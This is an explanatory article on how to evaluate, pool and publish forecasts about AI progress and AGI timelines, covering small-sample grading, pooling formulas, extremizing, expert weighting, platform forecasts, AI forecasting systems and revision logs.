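By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the eleven forecasts it tracks and counted one (20%) as a hit. The four misses were the claims by Hinton, Amodei and Musk, and Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

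Five claims are far too few to estimate how often such claims come true. With one hit in five, the usual 95% confidence interval for the long-run rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%. If the rate were 72%, a set of five would contain at most one hit about 2.4% of the time, and if it were 0.5%, a set of five would contain at least one hit about 2.5% of the time. This record is therefore too small to show whether most such claims are false.

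That interval is also valid only if the five are a random sample, but the website's own description is that it logs "the loudest" predictions. Extreme claims get more attention than moderate ones and fail more often. Predictions about 2025 in jessicata's list also mostly overestimated AI, and jessicata suggests a similar reason, which is that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to be those who expect impressive AI. LEAP asked everyone on its panel the same questions and mostly found that they underestimated AI. Both results can be correct, because the lists and the panel sampled different people.

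The grades can also mislead. The only forecast in the ledger graded a hit is Yudkowsky's on the olympiad gold, though he gave AI just a 16% chance of winning it. If AI had failed, that would have been a sensible forecast, but it would have been graded a miss. Two AI models independently agreed that Hinton's claim had "missed", but they used the ledger's own test of whether AI had displaced radiologists, so their agreement can't show that this was the right test.

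Grades also depend on the grader. The ledger lists Altman's claim about agents as missed, but Lifland and Kokotajlo, who wrote in their scenario that AI would function "more like employees" in 2025, consider that statement fairly accurate. The two statements differ, and the graders used different standards.

Lists of successful forecasters have the opposite fault. Matthews concludes from the good forecasts he describes that people who worried early about transformative AI deserve much more trust. He may be right, but he works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long funded such people, and he picked his examples after the results were known. If the 421 participants in AI Digest's survey had answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about four or five would have got at least nine right, and a journalist who interviewed only those participants would be very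 impressed by them even though they had just been lucky.

### Intervals that are too narrow

Forecasters can sometimes be shown to be overconfident before the outcomes are known. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. For many of these, he asked for a 90% interval, a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. One of the forecasts was the share of human participants that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest.

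No possible answer falls inside more than half of the intervals given for that question, because they were so narrow and so far apart. At least half will therefore miss, compared with the one in ten expected over many questions. Anyone could have avoided a miss by answering "0 to 100". Carlini reports the same overconfidence across all his questions, both among readers who expected AGI soon and among those who thought language models useless.

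His respondents were readers of a researcher's website, not leading figures, so the result doesn't prove that Hinton or LeCun would do the same. But a publisher can run this check on her own panel as soon as the answers arrive. Suppose six of twelve members give 2027 to 2033 as their 90% interval for the arrival of AGI, and the other six give 2036 to 2070. At least six of the intervals must be wrong, so she can tell that the members as a group are too sure of themselves before she knows which of them are wrong.

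### What a record can support

A short record can show that a person's dates are usually too early or too late. If each event were as likely to come after the stated date as before it, there would be only a 1 in 64 chance of six in a row coming after it. This assumes the forecasts are reasonably independent. Six forecasts about coding models in the same year tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide closer to one forecast's worth of evidence than six.

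The publisher should measure how much time each forecaster's predictions tend to be off by, and in which direction. It should include events that haven't happened yet, because leaving them out would make nearly every optimist look more accurate. Suppose a forecaster said "one year" four times, and two of the events took two years while the other two still haven't happened after four. The average delay is one year for the two events that happened, but it will be at least two years for all four.

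Ranking people takes far more data. To reliably tell a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time, a publisher would need about 350 graded yes-or-no forecasts from each. None of the leading figures discussed here has close to that many. The publisher could still rank two people with fewer forecasts if one were far worse than the other, or if both had answered the same long list of questions, as LEAP's panelists do.

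Several more forecasts can be checked soon. Musk later forecast superintelligence "for sure" by the end of 2026. In January 2026 Amodei suggested, again with the qualifier "may", that AI could handle most or all software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months (Fortune, 2026). Redwood Research expects Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 to be clearly false by the middle of that year.

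## Combining the panel's answers into one probability

Five people on an invented panel estimate the chance of AGI by the end of 2035. They use the same definition and answer 90%, 50%, 25%, 10% and 2%. To publish a single figure, the publisher has to pool these answers, which means combining them by a stated formula. The common formulas give figures from 25% to 35% for this panel, so the publisher should choose the formula before seeing the answers.

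### Three formulas

The mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of people:

mean = (90% + 50% + 25% + 10% + 2%) / 5 = 35.4%

The median is the middle answer, 25%. With an even number of answers, it is halfway between the middle two.

The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 90% means odds of 9 and 10% means odds of 1/9. The publisher converts each answer p into odds o, multiplies the odds of all n people together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability:

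o = p / (1 − p)

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

For this panel, the pooled odds are (9 × 1 × 0.333 × 0.111 × 0.0204)^(1/5) = 0.369, which convert to a probability of 0.369 / 1.369 = 26.9%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds (the log-odds) gives the same result.

| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five members | 35.4% | 25% | 26.9% |
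| Without the 2% member | 43.8% | 37.5% | 43.2% |
| The 2% member says 0.02% instead | 35.0% | 25% | 12.8% |

Losing one member of a panel this small moves the median by 12.5 points and the mean by 8.4. People often choose the median for its stability, but it is stable only when an answer already above or below it moves further away. The geometric mean of odds changes the most in both cases.

The geometric mean of odds also fails if anyone is certain. One answer of 0% makes the pooled figure 0% whatever the others say, and if another member says 100%, the result is undefined. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) points out that answers to ESPAI's question about extinction ran from 0% to 100%. Applying the formula to that survey therefore requires changing some of the answers.

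### Arguments for each formula

The mean is the right formula if one expert is reliable and the publisher has no idea which. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who say 1% and 10%. If each is equally likely to be the reliable one, the probability is 5.5%, whereas the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

The choice of formula matters most for rare disasters. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, compares the formulas on answers of 0.1% and 10%, which have a mean of 5.05% and a geometric mean of odds of about 1%. Suppose the disaster would cost $10 trillion. The expert who answered 0.1% expects a loss of $10 billion, and the one who answered 10% expects a loss of $1 trillion. If the two experts are equally likely to be right, the expected loss is the average, $505 billion, and 99% of it comes from the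 more worried expert's answer. A government that used the geometric mean of odds would budget for an expected loss of about $100 billion.

The mean also keeps related answers consistent. In an example from the same post, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The mean is 33.3% for each event, for a total of 100%. The geometric mean of odds gives 32.5% each, for a total of 97.5%, and the median gives 25% each, for a total of 75%. A publisher who asks about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress would have this problem with either of the other formulas.

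However, the mean can give far too much influence to someone who is wrong. A reader of the post imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and one person who puts it at 1 in 10. Their mean is about 1%, which would make the ticket seem well worth buying.

The geometric mean of odds works better if the people with extreme answers know more. Another reader simulated experts who all follow the same stream of evidence but stop watching at different times. Those who watch longest tend to end up closest to 0% or 100%, and the geometric mean of odds gives their answers more influence. This may apply to AI, since laboratory staff see results months before academics do. But extreme answers don't always come from knowledge. The post gives the example of a coin flipped twenty times. Someone who knows nothing about the coin gives any particular series of flips a chance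 of about one in a million, while someone who gives one series a 10% chance is claiming to know something. Similarly, a panelist may put extinction at 0.01% because he has never thought about how it could happen.

Results from ordinary forecasting questions favour the geometric mean of odds. On 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, its average Brier score was 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. The differences are small, and the questions were rarely about events with a probability far below 1%, where the formulas differ most.

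The median needs no special treatment for answers of 0% or 100%, and in a large survey a few careless answers hardly move it. In XPT, the median was much more accurate than the typical participant. But it doesn't reflect how high the most worried members' answers are. If the two most worried members of the invented panel both said 99%, the median would still be 25%.

A publisher should use the mean of the panel's answers when readers will multiply the probability by the size of a loss, as with catastrophic risk. The median is a reasonable choice for forecasts of next year's benchmark scores or revenue, where no single outcome is a disaster.

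### Extremizing

Some forecasters extremize the pooled figure, meaning they push it further from 50% by multiplying its log-odds by a factor greater than 1. The invented panel's 26.9% has log-odds of −0.998. Multiplying by 1.5 gives −1.497, or about 18%.

Moving the combined probability further from 50% than the panel's average can make sense because people with separate evidence should be more confident together than any of them is alone. Suppose two experts start at 50%, each finds different evidence against an event, and both end up at 25%. Each piece of evidence divides the odds by 3, from 1 to 1/3. Someone with both pieces would reach odds of 1/9, or a probability of 10%, but the average of the experts' answers is 25%.

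If both experts had read the same study, there would be only one piece of evidence, and 25% would be correct. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) shows that the best amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Leading AI researchers share most of their information, apart from some unpublished results, so there is little reason to extremize their pooled answer.

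The direction of the adjustment also depends on where the experts started. If the two experts had started at 10% and both moved to 25%, their separate evidence would together justify 50%. The pooled figure should therefore move away from the starting point, which need not be 50%. With a factor of 1.5 and a starting point of 10%, the invented panel's figure would rise from 26.9% to 40% instead of falling to 18%. Nobody knows the right starting point for AGI by 2035.

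Forecasters usually choose an extremizing factor by trying different values on past questions. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) warns that questions with known outcomes are needed to determine both the amount and the direction of extremizing. Forecasts of AGI have no such outcomes. Even with data, researchers could only narrow the best factor for one set of geopolitical questions to between about 1.2 and 3.9, which would put the invented panel's probability anywhere from 23% down to 2%. A panel on AGI should therefore leave its pooled answer as it is.

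### People who make the same mistake

Shared information also limits how much accuracy a publisher gains by adding members. Treat each member's answer as the best possible estimate plus an error, and suppose that all the errors are equally large on average. If the errors are unrelated, the variance of the average of n answers is one nth of a single person's. If any two members' errors have a correlation of r, it is (1 + (n − 1)r) / n of a single person's. The panel is then only as accurate as this number of independent people:

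effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten people whose errors correlate at 0.6 count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.56 independent people, and a thousand such people would count as about 1.67. If a typical error is 20 percentage points, averaging ten independent answers would reduce it to about 6 points, but averaging the ten correlated answers would reduce it only to 16.

Recruiting people who make different mistakes helps much more. Suppose five of the ten come from one research tradition and five from another, and errors correlate at 0.6 within a tradition but only 0.2 between them. The ten then count as about 2.3 independent people, which a panel from a single tradition could not match, however large it was.

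The 0.6 correlation is only an illustration. Measuring the real one would require many questions with known answers, and there are none yet about AGI. But it is unlikely to be near zero, since almost every forecaster in XPT and most in LEAP erred in the same direction on AI benchmarks. Panels of AI models probably have the same weakness. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked 241 models from 33 developers ESPAI's question, but the models learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent judges would be.

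### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

When the question is when something will happen, each panelist has a curve of probabilities that it will have happened by each year. A publisher can average the panelists' probabilities for a given year, or average the years in which their curves reach a given probability.

Suppose two forecasters both think AGI can't arrive before the start of 2027. One spreads her probability evenly over the following 6 years, so her median is the start of 2030. The other spreads his evenly over the following 66 years, so his median is the start of 2060.

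| Combined chance of AGI | Averaging probabilities | Averaging years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Early 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 50% | Mid-2032 | Start of 2045 |
| 90% | Late 2079 | Mid-2059 |

The same two forecasts give a combined median of 2032 by one method and 2045 by the other. The first forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive by the start of 2033, and the second gives a 27% chance that it will arrive by the start of 2045. Their average probability of arrival by the start of 2045 is therefore 64%, and a publisher who reported 50% would understate it.

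Averaging probabilities is the better method if either forecaster might be right. It keeps both the early date and the long wait, so the years when the combined probability reaches 10% and 90% are very far apart. Averaging years produces a narrower timeline that neither forecaster believes, in which AGI is most likely to arrive in decades when the first forecaster expects it to exist already.

Averaging years also fails when a few people give enormous numbers. Adamczewski reports that in the 2023 ESPAI, the median answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labor was 70 years, while the mean was about 784,000 years.

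Taking the median avoids the choice between combining the panel's probabilities for each year and combining its years for each probability. With an odd number of members, both methods give the same curve, because each member's probability only goes up over time.

### ESPAI's curve and Adamczewski's alternative

AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each ESPAI respondent's three answers and takes the mean of the curves' probabilities for each year. Adamczewski criticises both steps in his report, which AI Impacts published.

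A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. AI Impacts chose the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability, which treats an error of five percentage points the same near 99% as near 50%. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%, which cuts the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in several thousand. Adamczewski informally estimates that this rule fits more than 15% of the responses extremely badly.

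Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. The survey's overall result hardly changed, so the bad fits seem to matter little once AI Impacts averages the curves. He developed the new curves himself and keeps the full method private, but he published the fitted curves and his code, so others can check the comparison.

Replacing the mean with the median made a much larger difference. He also merged the questions about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL), giving each equal weight.

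| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2843 figure comes from a minority of respondents who think full automation of labor is very unlikely for centuries. Their answers hold the mean probability down well past the date by which most respondents are nearly certain it will have happened. The median doesn't depend on how extreme those answers are, so it starts rising later than the mean and gets close to 100% earlier. This makes the panel look more confident than its members are as a group. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement and chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether you combine years or probabilities.

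Adamczewski also tried the geometric mean of odds after raising very low probabilities to a floor and lowering very high ones to a ceiling. He had to set these limits at about 10% and 90% to get close to the ordinary mean, so using the ordinary mean is much like counting a 1% answer as 10%. He considers this an extreme way to treat the answers, especially since the survey asked half the respondents for the years when the chance would reach 10% and 90%. In the invented panel, changing the 2% answer to 10% would give a geometric mean of odds of 34.1%, close to the original mean of 35.4%.

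He argues for merging HLMI and FAOL because readers otherwise choose the date they like. Of twenty articles that cited the survey, seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the later FAOL date. The sample is small, but it shows a real problem. Printing both dates in the same sentence would address it better than merging them, because anyone quoting only one would have to leave out the other deliberately.

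Of his changes, Adamczewski is most confident about showing how much respondents disagree. Previous charts shaded a 95% confidence interval around the mean curve, which shows only how precisely the survey measured the mean. Adamczewski instead shades the range covering the middle half of respondents, because a band covering 95% of them would fill almost the whole chart. For 2048, the middle half's probabilities run from 1% to 60%.

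### Equal weights and earned weights

All these formulas give every panel member equal weight. A publisher could instead give more weight to members who have forecast well in the past. On the invented panel, giving half the weight to the member who said 90% and dividing the rest equally among the others would raise the mean from 35.4% to 55.9%, so the publisher would need good evidence that this member deserves the extra weight.

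The best-known system is Cooke's method, which Roger Cooke developed around 1990. Experts first answer test questions whose answers only the analysts know. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the experts answered test questions about past changes in food prices before estimating future ones.

In a standard version, each expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for every quantity. If she is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will be below her lowest figure, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these proportions by at least as much as she did. Her informativeness score rises as her ranges become narrower. The analyst multiplies the two:

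weight = calibration × informativeness

The analyst then scales the weights to add up to 1. Experts who give narrow ranges still get little weight if the true values often fall outside them. For example, an expert with a calibration of 0.5 and an informativeness of 1 gets five times the weight of one with a calibration of 0.05 and an informativeness of 2. The method also gives zero weight to experts below a cut-off, as *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) explains.

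According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Cooke and Goossens compared Cooke's method with equal weights in 45 studies, and it did better in 44. But the test favored Cooke's method, because they judged the results by calibration times informativeness, the same formula that had set the weights, and used the same test questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites other work in which equal weights do about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse.

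A fairer test uses new questions, as in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026), which simulates eight experts answering 20 test questions and then 40 new ones. Plain Cooke weights reduced the error score on the new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. When the analyst chose the cut-off that did best on the test questions, one or two experts got almost all the weight and most of the advantage disappeared. A simulation can't show whether skill on real test questions carries over to questions about AGI, but the result is a good reason not to replace the panel with one high scorer.

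Weighting panel members differently helps most when some are much worse than the rest. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that equal weights were competitive for panels of language models when every model was strong, but did badly when the panel included unreliable ones. Equal weights therefore suit a panel of twelve people chosen for their expertise better than an open online survey, which is more likely to include unreliable members.

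We also can't identify the better forecasters from a short record. If one person is right 70% of the time and another 60%, and both answer five yes-or-no questions, the weaker forecaster will score higher about a quarter of the time and tie about another quarter. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* cites Bolger and Rowe's estimate that, for Cooke's method, ten test questions are too few to tell whether experts are calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgments.

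Related questions make the shortage worse. By the formula for shared errors, 20 questions about AI benchmarks whose results correlate at 0.6 count as only 1.6 independent questions. The highest weights from such a record would mostly go to whoever expected fast progress that year. And in XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions and their views on long-run risk, so even reliable weights might not improve a forecast of extinction.

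Weighting by date has better support. On the Metaculus questions, giving recent forecasts more weight improved the geometric mean of odds from a Brier score of 0.130 to 0.116, a larger gain than from any change of formula. A panel can get much of this benefit by asking everyone to answer again before each edition.

### Discussion before pooling

Members can also discuss their answers before the publisher applies a formula. *Who to Trust?* (Methods Blog, 2018) describes the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which members first clarify the question and give private estimates. They then see how their estimates compare and discuss the differences with a facilitator. Everyone gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator pools these by formula.

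Panel members don't have to agree. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* kept scores anonymous in both rounds and did not seek consensus, to reduce peer pressure. It cites evidence that sharing information makes Delphi-style forecasts more accurate and that the IDEA protocol did well against prediction markets in early studies. The formula also stops the most confident speaker from deciding the result, which is useful because more confident people are no more accurate on average, according to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*.

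*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the protocol to estimate how much AI helps criminals, mainly in cyberattacks. Experts estimate, for instance, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware if a given coding task were the hardest its AI model could do. For each question, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. Superforecasters question the experts' reasons during the discussion. A single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, which few laboratory heads would accept.

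A risk model multiplies the probabilities of several steps, so Murray and colleagues have to decide whether to combine the experts' estimates before or after multiplying. They draw one expert at random, with equal chances, calculate the risk from that person's estimates alone, and repeat this many times. Averaging the estimates for each step first could give a figure that no expert believes. Suppose an attack has two steps, and one expert gives the first 90% and the second 10%, while another gives the reverse. Both put the probability of the whole attack at 9%, but the average for each step is 50%, and multiplying those averages gives 25%.

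Discussion also makes members' answers less independent, and some members may just move towards the numbers they were shown. Murray and colleagues ran a small test of this by sending a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities with reasons, having falsified three of the probabilities. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one expert and his field has plenty of past cases. A false probability of AGI would be much harder to spot.

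One round of written discussion is a realistic compromise for a panel of leading researchers. The publisher should keep the first answers and pool each round separately, so that readers can see how much the discussion changed the result.

### When to publish two numbers

A single figure misleads readers when the answers form two clusters. If five of nine members answer 80% and four answer 10%, the median is 80%. If one of the five is then replaced by someone who answers 10%, the median drops to 10%, although the other eight members have not changed. The mean falls only from 49% to 41%, but no member's answer is near either figure.

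Adamczewski found that ESPAI respondents' probabilities of full automation of labor by 2080 and by 2100 formed two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. When answers split this way, a small change in who replies can move the median a long way.

The publisher should look for an assumption that divides the clusters and publish both figures with it. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* notes that discussions between experts can reveal different causal models behind their answers. On AGI, the assumption might be whether AI research by AI compounds, since Field and colleagues found laboratory and academic researchers divided over explosive growth. She can test this by asking every member three questions:

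1. How likely is it that AI research by AI will compound?
2. If it does, how likely is AGI by the end of 2035?
3. If it doesn't, how likely is AGI by then?

Suppose members of one cluster give compounding a 90% chance and members of the other give it 10%, but all put AGI at 80% with compounding and 5% without. The first cluster's overall answer is then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 5% = 72.5%, and the second's is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 5% = 12.5%. The publisher can report 80% with compounding and 5% without, and say that the panel is split on whether to expect compounding. If the members had agreed about compounding but disagreed about what follows from it, she would have to look for another assumption.

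The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that used a condition in this way. Participants estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% on the condition that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. A reader who expects such AI can use the 18% figure without deciding which group to trust.

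Dividing a panel by profession is easier but less informative. The Forecasting Research Institute publishes separate LEAP medians for experts, superforecasters and the public. These medians show whether the groups differ but not which belief separates them, and each group may itself contain clusters.

With only twelve members, a gap between answers can appear by chance, so the publisher should report two clusters only if the members on one side of the gap give different reasons from those on the other.

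An official who has to decide today still needs one probability. If she thinks the two clusters in the example are equally likely to be right, she should use their mean, 42.5%. If she can wait, the assumption they disagree about is more useful to her than the mean, because evidence on whether AI research is compounding should arrive well before 2035.

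## Publishing the estimate and revising it

The publisher of a panel's pooled estimate will usually find other forecasts of roughly the same event, such as those from forecasting platforms, superforecasters, trend extrapolations, or AI systems built to forecast. She should print them beside the panel's figure, because readers will compare the numbers anyway and most won't know how the questions differ.

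### Metaculus's two AGI questions

On Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and change it later. The site has two long-running questions about AGI. According to The Decoder, a "weakly general" system has to do what a typical college graduate finds easy. For example, it must answer the math questions on an American college entrance exam from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. One system must have all the skills and be able to explain how it works.

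The second question, about the "first general AI system", is harder. A post on Longterm Wiki lists four conditions the system must meet. It must pass a very difficult Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and assemble a complicated model Ferrari. It must also average 90% on the MMLU knowledge test, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of the problems in a programming benchmark on the first attempt.

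| Question | Archived in February 2025 | June 2026 | October 2026 | Middle half of the forecast, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | October 2027 | June 2028 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| First general AI | April 2030 | February 2033 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The October dates are the latest medians from Metaculus. The oldest column is the least certain, since the archived copies of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) may show forecasts from before February 2025. Between June and October 2026, the date for the first general system moved more than two years earlier. A newspaper that compared those two months would report a dramatic change, but the October date is seven months later than the one in the archived copy.

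In late October, Metaculus displayed a forecast for weakly general AI whose first quartile, 23 September 2026, had already passed. Forecasters had therefore put a quarter of their probability on dates in the past. Some may think that an existing system will turn out to qualify, and others may not have returned to update their answers.

Neither date is a forecast of AGI as LEAP defines it. A system could meet all of Metaculus's conditions and still be unable to replace an accountant, and one that could replace every accountant might fail those conditions because it can't physically assemble the model Ferrari. A publisher who wants a comparable number should ask a platform to run her own question with the same resolution criteria.

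Forecasting platforms are a particularly poor source of estimates of extinction risk. On Metaculus, 168 forecasters together give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. But nobody could collect points for having predicted extinction correctly, so a forecaster who cares only about her score should answer 0% whatever she believes.

### Superforecasters and trends

LEAP's superforecasters answer the same questions as its experts, so a publisher can print the two groups' medians side by side without worrying about differences in definitions. The superforecasters' record on politics is a reason to take them seriously, but Todd found that they underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did, which is a reason not to give them extra weight on technical questions.

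A trend extrapolation also contains judgments, even though it looks more objective than either group. When Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates for the automated coder in April 2026, they gave four reasons. METR had released a new version of its measurements, and the team had added newly tested models. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of how long task lengths take to double, from 5.5 months to 4. And he lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

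If the doubling time stays constant, ten doublings take 55 months at the old rate and 40 at the new one. Cutting the required length to a third removes 1.6 doublings, which saves about six more months at the new rate. A publisher should therefore print the doubling time and the required length with any date extrapolated from a trend, so readers can substitute their own values.

### AI systems that forecast

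In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench is the Institute's test of forecasts about events that haven't happened yet. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. A system from Cassi AI placed first, and on the market questions it ranked above the superforecasters' median, which no AI had done before.

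The Institute's p-values for the leading systems range from 0.14 to 0.41. If a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme in 14% to 41% of such tests. The results therefore don't establish a difference in accuracy or prove that there is none. The Institute says they are more consistent with parity than with AI doing better.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers, both of which improve accuracy. The company also says some "market" questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, only require a sports database. Its earlier post,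 *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), quotes a forecaster who worries that with so many AI entries, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

The objection about the old human forecasts is sound, and the Institute acknowledges it and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. A separate contest avoids the problem by having people and machines forecast the same live questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional Metaculus forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, far too little to rule out chance. The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September. In July, Astral Codex Ten's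 *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that Metaculus users had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning that summer's cup.

Good Judgment's most important objection for a publisher concerns copying market prices. On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) measured how much this matters on the benchmark's index, where higher is better and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50.

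| Forecaster, on market questions | Score |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own models, without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Anyone who simply repeats the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, who also saw the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Dominus tested 527 forecasters, and 442 did significantly worse than the price. None clearly beat it after he corrected for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close, and their forecasts probably do contain some information that the price doesn't. But if a publisher shows an ordinary model a platform's forecast and asks the model for its own, it will mostly repeat the platform's.

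It is also unclear whether skill on these questions carries over to AGI, since most of the questions resolved so far had short deadlines. Many questions about AGI are conditional, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The post also rejects forecasts from two AI systems that put the chance of a treaty it supports, a verified US–China slowdown of AI, at 1% and 2.2%. It may be right that such questions are outside the systems' competence, but it admits that it looks bad to stop trusting them at that point.

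One AI system took five minutes and $8 to estimate the probability that colds in the United States would halve by 2040, so a publisher can afford to put her exact question to two or three systems. She can do this without showing them the panel's or the platform's number, and publish their forecasts with the instructions she gave. She should leave these forecasts out of the combined figure until the systems have a track record on long-range questions.

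### Combining a panel at 27% with a platform at 40%

Suppose a panel gives an event a 27% chance and a forecasting platform gives it 40%, on the same day and under the same resolution criteria. The publisher could weight them equally if she has no reason to trust one more. If she thinks the panelists' knowledge of unreleased systems makes their estimate much more reliable, she could give the panel 80% of the weight.

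| Weight on panel | Weight on platform | Calculation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 27% + 0.5 × 40% | 33.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 27% + 0.2 × 40% | 29.6% |

Averaging the log-odds instead would give 33.2% and 29.4%, so the choice of formula hardly matters when the two numbers are this close. The weights matter more, but they change the result by only four points, while the inputs differ by 13. Readers need to see both inputs because the gap between them is a better guide to the uncertainty than the combined figure.

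Equal weights may not be as equal as they look, because platform users read interviews with the same experts who sit on the panel. Suppose the platform's 40% is itself an average, half of it the panel's 27% and half the users' own information. Their own information must then point to 53%, since (27% + 53%) / 2 = 40%. When the publisher averages 27% and 40%, the panel's view gets its own half of the weight and half of the platform's, or 75% in total:

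0.75 × 27% + 0.25 × 53% = 33.5%

Giving the panel's view and the users' own information equal weight would have produced an answer of 40%. Nobody can observe the 53%, so she can't correct for the overlap exactly. But she can reduce it by recording the platform's forecast before publishing the panel's, and by asking panelists for their first answers before they see the platform's forecast. She should also say which panelists forecast on the platform.

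Agreement between sources can be weaker evidence than it looks. If a panel, a forecasting platform and an AI system all give about 30%, they may have relied on the same METR chart. In that case, their agreement is no reason to move the combined figure further from 50% or to publish a narrower range.

### Revising on fixed dates

A publisher should announce her revision dates in advance, for example 1 June and 1 December. Otherwise she can wait for a week when the estimate suits her, or revise it after every new AI model. She should also take Metaculus's forecast on a fixed date, since its median can move by two years in four months.

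Each revision needs a log entry with the old number, the new number and the reasons for the change. The numbered reasons from Kokotajlo and colleagues are a good model because a reader can tell which reflect new evidence (more models tested), a new measuring method (METR's new version) or a change of judgment (the lower requirement). The log should also record corrected mistakes and any change in the wording or the pooling rule. If the pooling rule changes, the publisher should calculate the new edition's estimate under both the old and new rules.

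A forecast with a fixed deadline can also change because time has passed. Suppose that at the end of 2026 someone gives a 27% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2035, spread evenly over the nine years at three points a year. If 2027 passes without AGI, 97 points of probability remain, of which 24 fall between 2028 and 2035, so her estimate drops to about 25%. Her only new information is that AGI didn't arrive in 2027, and this should be logged as the reason for the change.

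The most misleading changes in the estimate come from changes in the panel's membership. Suppose twelve panelists average 27%. Two who had answered 5% leave, and their replacements answer 45%. The other ten each raise their answer by one point. The average rises 7.5 points to 34.5%, but only 0.8 of those points come from people who changed their minds. The other 6.7 come from the replacements. The publisher should report the two parts separately. A median can't be divided this way, but the publisher can report the returning members' median at both dates.

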